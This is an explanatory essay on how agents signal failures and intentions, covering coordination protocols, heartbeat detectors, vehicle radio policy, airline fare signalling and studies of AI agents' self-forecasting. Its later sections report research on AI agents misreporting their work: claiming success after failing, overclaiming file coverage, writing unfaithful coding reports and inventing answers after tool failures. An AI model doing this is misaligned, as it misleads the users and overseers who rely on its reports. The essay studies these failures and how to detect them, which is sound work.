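| Method | Pairs that passed | Pairs that had to run one after the other |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work without coordination | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, reserving all listed edits at the start | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claim Plane, reserving contingent edits when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Always one after the other | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

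The sample is too small to rank the methods, as Nikolaev says. Two of them ran every pair one after the other, yet one passed six pairs and the other four, so chance may explain much of the difference. The test does show that the mechanism depends on agents knowing in advance what they will edit, because the more flexible version of Claim Plane stopped two runs when agents attempted edits they hadn't listed.

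Claim Plane's guarantee holds only if every edit passes through it. An agent that can write directly to the disk can bypass it, much like an aircraft without a transmitter in drone airspace.

A coordinator can also give advice without being able to refuse a plan. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes one for factories. In its example, a scheduling agent registers a batch that will use 92 per cent of peak load from 14:00 to 16:00, and an energy agent registers a limit of 80 per cent from 13:00 to 17:00. The system detects the conflict before the batch starts and suggests delaying it until 17:00, but a person or the agent concerned can reject the suggestion. Markaj and colleagues have tried this in one simulated scenario, so it remains a proposal, like MPAC, Claim Plane and CloudWeaver.

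### When the coordinator itself fails

MPAC's current software uses a single coordinator. If the coordinator stops, the agents may go on planning but must not change anything they share, so one crash halts the whole team's work. That is tolerable for coding, but a drone in flight can't pause until a server restarts. When the coordinator restarts, it restores its records and checks whether any agent changed something shared while it was down. Qian and colleagues have not tested what happens if two coordinators both believe they are in charge.

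The drone standard reduces this risk by dividing the work among several suppliers, so if one fails, the others can still exchange plans. Several synchronised copies of the index can also run at once.

In *A Gossip-Enhanced Communication Substrate for Agentic AI*, Khan, Habiba and Khan (2025) argue that central directories are single points of failure and work badly when agents constantly join and leave. They propose that agents gossip instead, passing news among themselves without a centre. Urgent warnings would spread aggressively, and routine updates such as battery levels would spread more slowly. They present this as a research agenda and as an addition to existing protocols, not a replacement.

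Gossip scales well, but it takes several rounds. If each informed agent tells one other agent per round, the number who know can at most double each round, so news from one agent needs at least 10 rounds to reach 1,000. A working coordinator can spread the same news in two steps, by receiving one message and then sending one to each agent. Gossip also doesn't determine how agents should respond. If 50 agents learn that a peer has failed, several may take over its task at once unless they share a rule for choosing one.

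In the Ripple Effect Protocol, which Chopra and colleagues proposed in 2025, an agent helps its peers adjust by sending them its decision and how that decision would change if conditions did. A shop's agent might report that it is ordering 10 crates and would order 3 more if the price fell by a tenth. Chopra and colleagues report improvements of 41 to 100 per cent over A2A messaging in simulations of a supply chain, a shared fishery and a group choosing films. The approach suits quantities that agents can change a little at a time, so it would help less with the virtual machine, which either exists or doesn't.

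### Negotiation, mediation and rules in a power grid

Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, compared settlements with and without a third party. They simulated a local power grid in which two language-model agents had conflicting goals for the diesel generators and batteries. Electricity from the grid was expensive at the hour tested, so the cost agent favored running the generators and discharging the batteries. The resilience agent favored saving the fuel and charging the batteries.

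The agents negotiated directly, through a mediator that was also a language model, or through a fixed formula. The formula starts with the average of their two proposals. In later rounds, it gives each agent a weight:

**weight = distance of its first proposal from the last compromise / distance of its current proposal from the last compromise**

The next compromise is the weighted average of the current proposals. An agent that moves closer to the last compromise therefore gains influence.

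A simplified example uses one number for all the generators and another for all the batteries. The cost agent first asks for 0.6 megawatts (MW) from the generators and 0.34 MW from the batteries. The resilience agent asks for no diesel power and wants to charge the batteries at 0.34 MW. The first compromise is 0.3 MW of diesel and no battery use. If the cost agent now accepts 0.3 MW of diesel but still asks for 0.34 MW from the batteries, its weight rises to about 1.3, while the resilience agent, which hasn't changed its request, stays at 1. The new compromise is about 0.17 MW of diesel and 0.05 MW of battery discharge. The cost agent has given up some diesel power, which matters less to it, and gained some battery power.

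Poudel and colleagues ran 20 trials of each method. They scored the result for each agent from 0 (its worst outcome) to 1 (its best):

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Average of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation gave both agents better average results than the formula. The agents also reached settlements that neither could improve on without harming the other, though the results varied more between trials. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structure made the results steadier and fairer but less efficient. The gain in fairness doesn't show in the averages, where the gap between the two agents was 0.07 for both direct negotiation and the formula, and 0.12 for the mediator. Poudel and colleagues judged fairness trial by trial, and settlements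 that favour one agent in one trial and the other in the next can cancel out in an average.

These results weaken the case for a coordinator when two agents have time to bargain, but an urgent failure may not leave that time. In one set of trials that Poudel and colleagues describe in detail, direct negotiation took 5 rounds and mediation took 9. The formula hadn't produced agreement after 10, so the system imposed the latest compromise. Two agents negotiating alone have no such fallback unless they agree on one beforehand.

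## The view that agents should rely on observation and say less

Warnings to teammates and reports to a coordinator both depend on the sender being able and willing to send them. Some engineers therefore want each agent to stay safe using only what it can observe, with messages as an extra. Version 7.1 of TCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, partly follows this approach, since it no longer gives an aircraft's announced direction priority over its observed movement. Another reason to send less is that messages can expose a weakness, help sellers fix prices or crowd a shared radio channel.

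### Detecting an agent that has stopped

A program that has crashed can't report it, so other programs usually check for its heartbeat, a message it sends at regular intervals while running. If no heartbeat arrives within a set timeout, they treat the program as failed. This works whether or not the program predicted the crash.

The hard part is choosing the timeout. Suppose a program sends a heartbeat every second and the others suspect a crash after 3 seconds without one. A crash comes on average half a second after a heartbeat, so they detect it about 2.5 seconds later. But if network delays stretch one gap in 10,000 beyond 3 seconds, they will also suspect a healthy program about nine times a day. With a 10-second timeout, which perhaps one gap in 10 million exceeds, false suspicions fall to about one every four months, but a real crash goes undetected for about 9.5 seconds.

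In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), Chandra and Toueg describe failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means the detector eventually suspects every crashed process, and accuracy limits how often it suspects working ones. No detector can fully guarantee both on a network that loses messages or delays them without limit. Renault (2020) notes in lecture slides that real detectors guarantee completeness but sometimes suspect working processes.

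Chandra and Toueg proved that processes can reach consensus, meaning agreement on a single value, even if their failure detector never stops making mistakes. In one of their algorithms, the processes take turns as leader. The others wait until they receive the leader's proposal or suspect that the leader has crashed, then move on to the next leader. A decision needs a majority, and any two majorities share at least one process, which passes the earlier value on to later leaders. A false suspicion can therefore waste a round but can't produce conflicting decisions. The algorithm needs more than half of the processes to keep working, and it needs the detector to eventually stop suspecting at least one of them, but the detector may go on wrongly suspecting all the others.

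Mistakes do more harm when agents act on a suspicion without such an algorithm. If a second drone takes over a delivery because the first was slow to reply, both may arrive at the same landing pad.

Aguilera, Chen and Toueg (1997), in *Heartbeat*, removed the timeout for one task, delivering messages over an unreliable network. Each process counts the heartbeats it receives from a neighbour and resends an unacknowledged message only when the count has risen. The count stops if the neighbour has crashed, which ends the retries, but keeps rising if the neighbour is only slow, so the message eventually gets through. The sender never has to decide whether its neighbour has failed, a decision that a drone can't avoid when it has to choose a landing site within seconds.

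Heartbeats are also messages, so relying on them doesn't quite amount to saying little. If 100 agents each send one to all the others every second, the network carries 9,900 a second. Sending them only to a single monitor cuts that to 100, but Renault points out that a central process becomes a bottleneck. Heartbeats also miss gray failures. And if an agent knows it is about to stop, one message saves the others from waiting for a missed heartbeat. Agents still need a way to detect silent crashes, but that is no reason to withhold a warning when they can give one.

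### Driving among vehicles that send nothing

Pedestrians, deer and most cars don't transmit warnings, so a self-driving car has to avoid them using its own sensors. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, says its system "does not rely on a constant wireless connection to operate safely". An onboard computer uses dozens of sensors, including 29 cameras on each Jaguar, to identify objects and plan the route in real time. Waymo also isolates steering and braking from outside communication to protect against hackers.

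Peña (2026), Waymo's chief safety officer, reported in *Written Testimony* to the US Senate that the company's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver. They had a tenth as many crashes with serious injuries or worse as human drivers covering the same distance in comparable conditions, and a fifth as many crashes with any injury. These are the company's own comparisons. They show that a car can be much safer than human drivers without depending on a constant wireless link, but they don't show whether warnings from other cars would make it safer still.

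Other developers took a similar position in discussions summarised in ITS America's *Cross-Industry Automated Vehicle Policy Discussion Report* (2021). Carmakers said they were building automated vehicles to work with or without V2X, the radio links between vehicles and their surroundings, though they also called it a great tool for road safety. Technology companies were the most enthusiastic about V2X, but some were designing vehicles to work without it because they feared the government would take away the radio frequencies. Part of the industry's reliance on sensors was therefore a response to regulation rather than a judgement that radio adds little.

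The analyst Abuelsamid (2021) accepts the main argument for this view. In *Vehicle-to-Everything Communications Spurred by Automated Driving*, he writes that an automated vehicle must navigate "solely based on what it can see and hear, just as human drivers do". But he also wants every such vehicle to have a radio, because its sensors can't detect what is behind obstacles.

At the blind bend in the opening example, a car that can see 50 metres ahead can protect itself by observation alone if it drives slowly enough to stop within that distance. With the reaction time and braking assumed in that example, its limit is about 61 km/h. If a computer reacts in half a second, the limit rises to about 78 km/h, so a driverless car would barely need to slow down from 80. It would have to keep to that limit even if it had a radio, because the road may not be clear just because no warning has arrived.

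This rule works for a stationary car on a dry road. It doesn't protect a car when another shoots out from behind a building, or when ice beyond the bend doubles the stopping distance. A camera also can't detect a falling voltage. In such cases, a message gives the receiver information it couldn't have obtained by driving carefully and looking.

### The US plan to put a radio in every new car

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) used the same argument to propose making radios mandatory. It issued an advance notice in August 2014, according to the Department of Transportation, and published the full proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications*, in January 2017. The rule would have required all new cars and other light vehicles to send and receive messages about speed, heading and braking.

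NHTSA wrote that radio could reach around corners and through other vehicles, and that its range of 300 metres or more was nearly double that of some sensors. A radio message could also report a driver's braking or steering before the car's movement made it obvious. NHTSA also addressed the objection that sensors would catch up by the time enough cars had radios. It replied that radio and sensors would remain complementary.

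Its estimates covered warnings to drivers about cars crossing their path at an intersection and warnings to drivers turning left across oncoming traffic.

| | Estimate for full deployment |
|---|---|
| Crashes prevented per year | 424,901 to 594,569 |
| Lives saved per year | 955 to 1,321 |
| Cost per new vehicle | $135 to $301 |
| Total cost in 2051 | $2.2 billion to $5.0 billion |
| Savings from fewer crashes in 2051 | $53 billion to $71 billion |

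For comparison, police recorded about 5.5 million crashes a year from 2010 to 2013, with about 33,000 deaths. The plan was forecast to prevent roughly 8 to 11 per cent of that number of crashes and 3 to 4 per cent of the deaths. The rule required only the radio, so the forecasts assume that carmakers would add both warnings voluntarily.

NHTSA considered a mandate necessary because a radio is of little use to its buyer until many other drivers have one. Each buyer also makes other equipped cars safer without being paid for it. NHTSA did not expect the savings to exceed the accumulated costs until sometime between 2029 and 2032, after a phase-in from 2021 to 2023.

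The estimate left out what the radio frequencies would be worth for other uses. In November 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) reassigned 45 of the 75 megahertz reserved for transport to unlicensed devices. It also required most of the remainder to switch from DSRC, the technology in NHTSA's proposal, to a newer one derived from mobile phone networks. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 20 November 2023. In the Federal Register (2023), it cited the new technology and the FCC's decision, and said that it could not reasonably revise the rule at that time.

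NHTSA had received 492 comments. Most organisations broadly supported a mandate, while most individuals were worried about hacking, privacy or the health effects of radio waves. NHTSA did not cite these worries as grounds for withdrawal, and it still wrote that such radios "hold tremendous promise to improve safety". The decision therefore lends little support to the idea that cars can manage with sensors alone. The department also drafted a plan to speed up the use of V2X, on which the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, commented in 2024, according to its *Automated Vehicles Responses to Federal Notices and Requests for Comments*.

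### What a message gives away

A broadcast reaches everyone in range, including people the sender would prefer not to tell. A delivery robot that announces a failed camera alerts thieves as well as other robots. Tambe's STEAM rules allowed for this by counting the risk that an enemy overhears a message as a reason not to send it. A failure signal can also reveal commercial information. If a supplier's agent warns that the supplier will run out of a part next week, rivals learn they can charge more.

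Routine messages also create a privacy problem, since anyone with enough roadside receivers could reconstruct a car's journeys. NHTSA's proposal would have kept owners' names, addresses and vehicle identification numbers out of the messages, along with any data "reasonably linkable" to a person. Excluding all linkable data is difficult, because a record of journeys that start at the same house every morning can identify the driver without a name.

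One reply is that agents can send only what receivers need. The robot can announce that it will stand still for ten minutes without giving the reason. Agents can also send messages only when something happens. A car that transmits a warning during a breakdown leaves a much shorter trail than one that reports its position several times a second on every trip. An expiry time does less for privacy, because an eavesdropper can keep a copy of a message after honest receivers have started ignoring it.

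### How airlines announced fares to each other

Intention signals can also harm people outside the conversation. In December 1992, the US government sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), a joint venture that collected their fares and distributed them at least once every weekday. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) alleges that the airlines used ATP's database to negotiate prices.

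Each fare could carry a "first ticket date", when sales would start, and a "last ticket date", when they would end. Suppose three airlines charge $200 on a route. The first files a fare of $240 with a first ticket date two weeks away, but keeps selling at $200. If the second files $240 with the same date and the third doesn't, the first can postpone or withdraw the increase. If all three file the same fare and date, the increase takes effect on that date. An airline that raised its price immediately would lose customers while it waited for the others to follow. By announcing the increase in advance, it could find out whether they would follow while still selling at the old price.

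Codes attached to the fares could link one route to another. Suppose airline A discounts a route that matters to airline B. B could respond with a discount on one of A's profitable routes, set to expire in a few days, and use matching details to show that the two discounts were connected. A would understand that B was offering to end its discount if A did the same. Travel agents couldn't see these codes and could look up only one route at a time. The dates also changed too often to help passengers plan.

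United and USAir settled when the suit was filed, without admitting anything. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994), the other six settled in March 1994, and investigators estimated that the scheme had inflated fares by up to $1.9 billion between 1988 and 1992.

The settlement with United and USAir let the airlines publish fares that customers could buy immediately, advertise the end date of a new promotional fare, and say in general terms that rising costs would push up prices. It banned first ticket dates altogether, along with codes whose only purpose was to link fares. In effect, the airlines could make announcements that were useful to customers but could not exchange detailed, non-binding proposals with each other.

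Agents that sell things could follow similar rules. A drone operator has to share the airspace and times of its flights to prevent collisions, but other operators don't need to know its future prices or its customers. Rivals would find flight plans much less useful than future prices for price-fixing, although they could still use the plans to divide up an area.

Narrow rules need enforcement. In *U.S. v. American Airlines* (2004), the Justice Department asked the court to hold American in contempt, and the two sides settled within two months. More recently, in the trial over JetBlue's planned merger with Spirit, the government's main economic expert, Gautam Gowrisankaran, testified that airlines still try to signal each other through the same database, Air Freight News reports. In a practice known as "flashing", they change a price and soon cancel the change. A short-lived message can therefore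 still help sellers collude, and its short life may even make it cheaper to send.

### Whether the messages crowd the channel

The remaining objection is that constant messages use up radio capacity. Arockiasamy and Vinel (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data*, tested this with drone recordings of real German traffic, covering 110,516 vehicles at six motorway sites and 8,233 at four urban intersections. They reproduced the vehicles' movements in a simulator and gave each vehicle a virtual transmitter for the routine position messages.

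The channel was busy less than 10 per cent of the time on average at every site. The load peaked at about 8 per cent in the busiest motorway recording, with around 78 vehicles, and at 2 per cent in the busiest intersection recording, with 16 vehicles. European cars have a mechanism that makes them transmit less when the channel fills up, and it almost never held back a transmission. At intersections, however, receivers discarded about 3 per cent of messages during short bursts.

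Distance disrupted communication more than congestion did. On motorways, a car received an update from another about every 0.17 to 0.19 seconds overall, but only every 0.8 to 1.0 seconds from cars more than 200 metres away. At 130 km/h, a car travels up to 36 metres in that longer interval. At intersections, reception became unreliable beyond 150 metres.

The simulation probably understates the load on a long, busy motorway. Each recording covered only about 420 metres of road, so no messages came from cars farther away. A radio that can pick up cars 800 metres away in both directions would cover 1,600 metres, almost four times as much road. If traffic were equally dense throughout, the peak of 8 per cent would become roughly 30 per cent. The channel would still have room, but less of it for breakdown warnings or for cars to share what their cameras see, neither of which the simulation included.

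Radio capacity is thus a weak reason for cars not to transmit at present, especially since so few have the equipment. Drivers' attention may be a tighter limit, because 78 cars sending at the rate in the motorway simulation produce about 450 messages a second. A computer can discard nearly all of them, but a driver can't read even one a second, so the car's software has to select the few that are worth an alert.

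## Whether AI agents can tell that they are about to fail

The reliability of a warning depends on how well the sender knows its own condition. The stranded car can measure its falling voltage, but a language-model agent halfway through a programming task has no comparable measurement and has to judge whether its own work will succeed. If it judges badly, requiring it to warn others achieves little, and a coordinator that collects its reports will be misinformed.

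### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an agent takes on 1,000 tasks and fails 20 of them. If it gives a 2 per cent chance of failure every time, its forecasts are perfectly calibrated but useless, because they are the same for the 20 failures as for the 980 successes. A second agent gives a 60 per cent chance of failure for each of the 20 tasks it goes on to fail and 40 per cent for each of the others. Its forecasts are badly calibrated, since they add up to about 400 expected failures. But a receiver that ignored every forecast below 50 per cent would catch all 20 failures with no false alarms.

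The second agent has good discrimination, meaning its forecasts separate failures from successes. Researchers usually measure this with AUROC, the probability that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The first agent scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and the second scores 1. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can correct poor calibration by rescaling the numbers, but rescaling can't add information about which tasks will fail.

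Real agents fall between these extremes, so someone has to choose how high the forecast must be before the agent sends a warning. The table uses invented rates for a fairly good forecaster, again with 20 failures in 1,000 tasks.

| Threshold for a warning | Failures caught | Successes wrongly flagged | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
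| Medium | 60% | 5% | 12 | 49 | 20% |
| High | 30% | 1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |

Most warnings are false at every threshold because successes are much more common than failures. If half of the tasks failed, the medium threshold would produce 300 true warnings and 25 false ones.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a false alarm does. In the example of the scout with the flickering camera, an unnecessary halt wasted 10 minutes, and even a warning at the high threshold would not quite justify halting. Restarting a program often wastes less time. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) describes a monitor that stops programming agents when they seem likely to fail. It is tuned to catch as many failing runs as possible while wrongly stopping no more than a fixed share of successful ones. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that,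 with that share set at 5 per cent, the monitor cut the amount of text the models processed by 15 to 20 per cent.

### Asking agents for their chances

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models to estimate their chances on 100 programming tasks. They drew the tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code across about four files. A separate run of the same model made each estimate at one of three points:

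- **Before the work:** It could read the task and the existing code but not change or run anything.
- **During the work:** It saw what the working agent had done after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its steps.
- **After the work:** It reviewed the finished change.

In a variant of the last step, called adversarial review, the instructions told the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | After, ordinary review | After, adversarial review |
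|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were far too confident and were poor at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.58 after ordinary review. It was slightly higher before the work began, at 0.53 to 0.64, even though the models had less information then. With only 100 tasks, this difference could be due to chance, but one case shows how it could arise. Asked beforehand about adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, a model estimated a 45 per cent chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact name the setting needed. A reviewer that saw the finished, plausible-looking code raised the estimate to 82 per cent, but the code failed.

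An agent would naturally base a warning of imminent failure on the estimates it makes during the work. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent at the first checkpoint to 17 per cent at the last, but it fell almost equally for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed. Its confidence dropped in 97 per cent of the tasks, so if it had broadcast a warning in each of those, other agents would have learned almost nothing from the warnings.

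Adversarial review reduced overconfidence. Ordinary reviewers gave 72 per cent of the failing tasks at least a 70 per cent chance of success, compared with 45 per cent for adversarial reviewers. In one failed task, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85 per cent chance of success. An adversarial reviewer gave it 25 per cent after noticing that another part of the program would still leave out the new field.

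For GPT, though, adversarial review lowered the estimates by about the same amount whether the task succeeded or failed, so it improved calibration but not discrimination. Simple statistical rescaling of GPT's ordinary estimates calibrated them much better than adversarial review did. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for failing tasks, which suggests they found some real bugs, but the sample is too small to be sure. Adversarial review also raised the price of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

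Polling several models doesn't solve the problem either. In 87 per cent of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13 per cent of those forecasts were right.

Stronger models have come out since, and their calibration may improve simply because they solve more tasks. A model that always estimates a 77 per cent chance of success will be almost perfectly calibrated once it succeeds about three times in four, even though that estimate doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail. Tests of newer models therefore need to report discrimination as well as calibration.

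### Why early estimates are so poor

Agents can do better at the very end of a task. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models with downloadable weights (GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5) research difficult questions, mostly on the web, and state their confidence after every step. AUROC averaged 0.85 at the final step, but it was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and still below 0.70 after 90 per cent of the steps. Measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to each word did no better at the earlier stages.

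Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. In one run, an agent was looking for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over four searches. The fourth search combined all the clues and led to the right person, and confidence then rose to 95 per cent. A warning at the fourth step would have come just as the agent was about to succeed. On the hardest English-language set of web questions, 87 per cent of runs had at least one such change, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence became more informative after the last change in a run.

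The final score of 0.85 is much better than the score for reviewers of finished code, possibly because a research agent can check its answer against a web page, while the code reviewers could read the program but had no test results. A warning at the final step can still stop a teammate from relying on a bad answer, but it comes too late for anyone to prepare for the failure. In Li and colleagues' experiments, using the final confidence to decide whether to start again worked better than intervening partway through.

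### Training agents to forecast failure

The models in these studies had no special training in forecasting their own results. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained agents to state a confidence c with every action and rewarded them according to how the attempt ended:

**reward for confidence = 1 − (c − Y)²**

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 20 per cent, an agent that always states 0.2 receives an average reward of 0.84, while one that always states 0.9 receives only 0.35. Stating the true probability gives the highest average reward, so the reward favours honest forecasts over cautious or boastful ones.

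The main live test used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Agents attempted each task several times, so Hathidara could separate an agent's ability to recognise that a task is too hard for it from its ability to recognise that a particular attempt is going wrong. An overall score combines the two. The table gives AUROC over the first three steps, and the "after" column covers four versions of the training.

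| What the score compares | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All successful and failed attempts | 0.69 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Easier and harder tasks | 0.83 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.66 |

Training improved the overall score because the agents got better at predicting which tasks would fail. They did not get measurably better at predicting which attempts would fail. Their calibration improved greatly, largely because they learned to expect failure. Their average confidence dropped from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16 per cent, and only 6 per cent of steps belonged to successful attempts.

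TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, was a small exception. There, the trained agent became better at telling apart attempts at the same task in the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the whole game. The tests used only Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, which date from 2024 and are small by current standards. A larger model might learn more from the same training.

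Predicting which tasks will fail is useful before work starts, because an agent can reject a task and let another agent take it. But a warning of imminent failure concerns one attempt, which may be failing at a task the agent usually completes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* raises the question of whether external monitors detect failing attempts or just hard tasks. Some monitors score highly, such as 0.94 on simulated telecom support, but part of that score may come from separating hard tasks from easy ones.

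A separate program can also estimate an agent's chance of success from the record of its run. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, reduced each record to 48 numbers that describe, for example, the model's confidence in its words in the first and last steps and how much this varied in between. A simple formula, fitted to runs with known results, then turned the numbers into a probability of success. They tested this method on eight sets of questions and tasks, with models including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B.

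On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 66 percentage points to 3, but AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. The formula had mostly learned the agent's overall failure rate, so it resembled the agent in the opening example that gave the same forecast every time. On easier factual questions, AUROC improved more, from 0.66 to 0.75.

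The calibration also doesn't always hold when the task changes. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the formula to multiple-choice questions and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, the gap was 50 points. A version fitted to seven sets of questions had a smaller gap of 12 points on an unfamiliar set of tasks, but its AUROC was only 0.65. The method also needs the complete run, so it can't yet provide an early warning.

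### Agents that report success after failing

An agent can also fail and report that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and measures it by comparing the agent's report with the state of the system. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way, but the database has no record of it.

Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them and claimed success in 616 of those failures, or about 6 per cent of all conversations. The share of failures that agents claimed as successes ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 79 per cent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at about 30 to 35 per cent. In a second benchmark, where agents operate everyday apps, the share ranged from 67 to 89 per cent, but the models were much older,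 such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

In the customer-service test, false success made up 45 to 48 per cent of failures for airlines and shops, but only 3 per cent in telecom support, where the simulated customer could check whether the phone worked. That 3 per cent is only 15 cases in one field, so something else about telecom tasks may explain the difference. But if checking does prevent false success, a receiver that can test a result needs to rely less on the sender's honesty.

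Other language models were poor at spotting false success from the conversations, because they tended to classify conversations that ended confidently as successes. None of the five that Advani tried scored above 0.65, while a much simpler program that counts words and phrases scored 0.83. When this program flagged the most suspicious 10 per cent of conversations, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, but half of its flags were false alarms.

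These results don't show whether the agents knew that they had failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it tested claims that an agent could check against its own record. The researchers asked agents to review collections of files and say how much they had covered, then used the logs to see which files the agents had opened. A file counted if the agent had read a single line unique to it.

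Their tests also covered newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four models with downloadable weights. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80 per cent of those incomplete runs, it either claimed to have read everything or failed to mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled the user least often, in 59 per cent of its incomplete runs. Every GPT-5.6 version did so in at least 90 per cent, even though OpenAI had earlier trained a model to admit when a task was impossible.

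Smyth and colleagues chose tasks that brought out this behaviour, which simpler tasks didn't do reliably, so the rates won't apply to all work. But agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32 per cent.

Reports from everyday programming are somewhat better. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a program's missing database tables, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code was discarding every command that should have created a table, because each one began with a comment.

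That agent may well have believed its report, but its work record contained evidence against the report that another program could look for. Yang and colleagues built a checker from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record. It scored 93 per cent on a measure that balances missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than the same model scored when given only a general request to find false claims. Checking a report against the record therefore seems much easier than forecasting failure halfway through a task.

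Agents' admissions of failure are more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which models build and improve other agents, agents admitted failure or partial completion in 21 reports, and the records contradicted none of them. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed the work was complete. Agents can still be wrong about their limitations. One reported having no web access when it could have used a script. But agents receiving these signals generally have more reason to worry about unreported failures than about false reports of failure, at least when the signals describe finished work.

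### When a tool fails

Agents report failures much more honestly when a tool's output shows that it failed. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions it could answer only with a tool, such as a request for the balance of a fictional bank account. The tool always failed. Sometimes it returned an error or a timeout, and sometimes it reported success but returned something useless, such as "#Zx!!" instead of the balance.

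The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if the agent gave a value without a warning or invented a reason for refusing, such as a privacy policy. With their standard instructions, this happened in 14 per cent of 688 cases. The rate was 10 per cent with neutral instructions and 25 per cent with those that come with CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building agents. The type of failure mattered more than the instructions:

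| What the tool returned | Dishonest replies under the standard instructions |
|---|---|
| A server error or a timeout | 0% |
| "Success", but with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "Success", but with no data | 8% |
| "Success", but with garbled text | 23% |
| "Success", but with the value blacked out | 45% |

One addition to the instructions cut the overall rate from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent. It required the agent to begin its answer with a line stating whether the retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure. This gave the agent an approved way to report that it had no answer. The effect was weaker with instructions from existing toolkits. CrewAI's rate fell from 28 to 6 per cent in a test on half of the subject areas, and another toolkit's rate only halved.

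The status line is a simple failure signal that other software can read, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. Every tool call in the experiment failed, so an agent that always wrote "FAILED" would have been right every time. Sethi and colleagues tested the status line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Three other models also tended to invent answers, and the smaller ones did so more often.

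Tests of newer models fit this pattern. The technology website Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic had Claude models summarise a programming session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries in 65 per cent of cases, Fable 5 in 4.6 per cent and Opus 4.8 in 3.7 per cent. Yet Fable 5 misled the user in three-quarters of its incomplete file reviews. A likely reason is that a failing test produces an error message, while nothing alerts an agent to a file it hasn't opened. Honesty can also depend on instructions. Anthropic found that its later Mythos 5.1 more often complied with requests to state things it knew to be false.

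### How long failures stay hidden in practice

Wu studied a personal-assistant system in real use that ran about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, 22 silent failures led to full investigations. These failures had gone unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days.

In one case, a single malformed character caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake saved the error messages where the system normally kept its research notes. The language model that summarised the notes received the system's own error messages instead of research. To explain them, it invented a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and the user received this as a routine report. The most important repair was to send the error messages to a separate channel, so that the model would no longer treat them as research.

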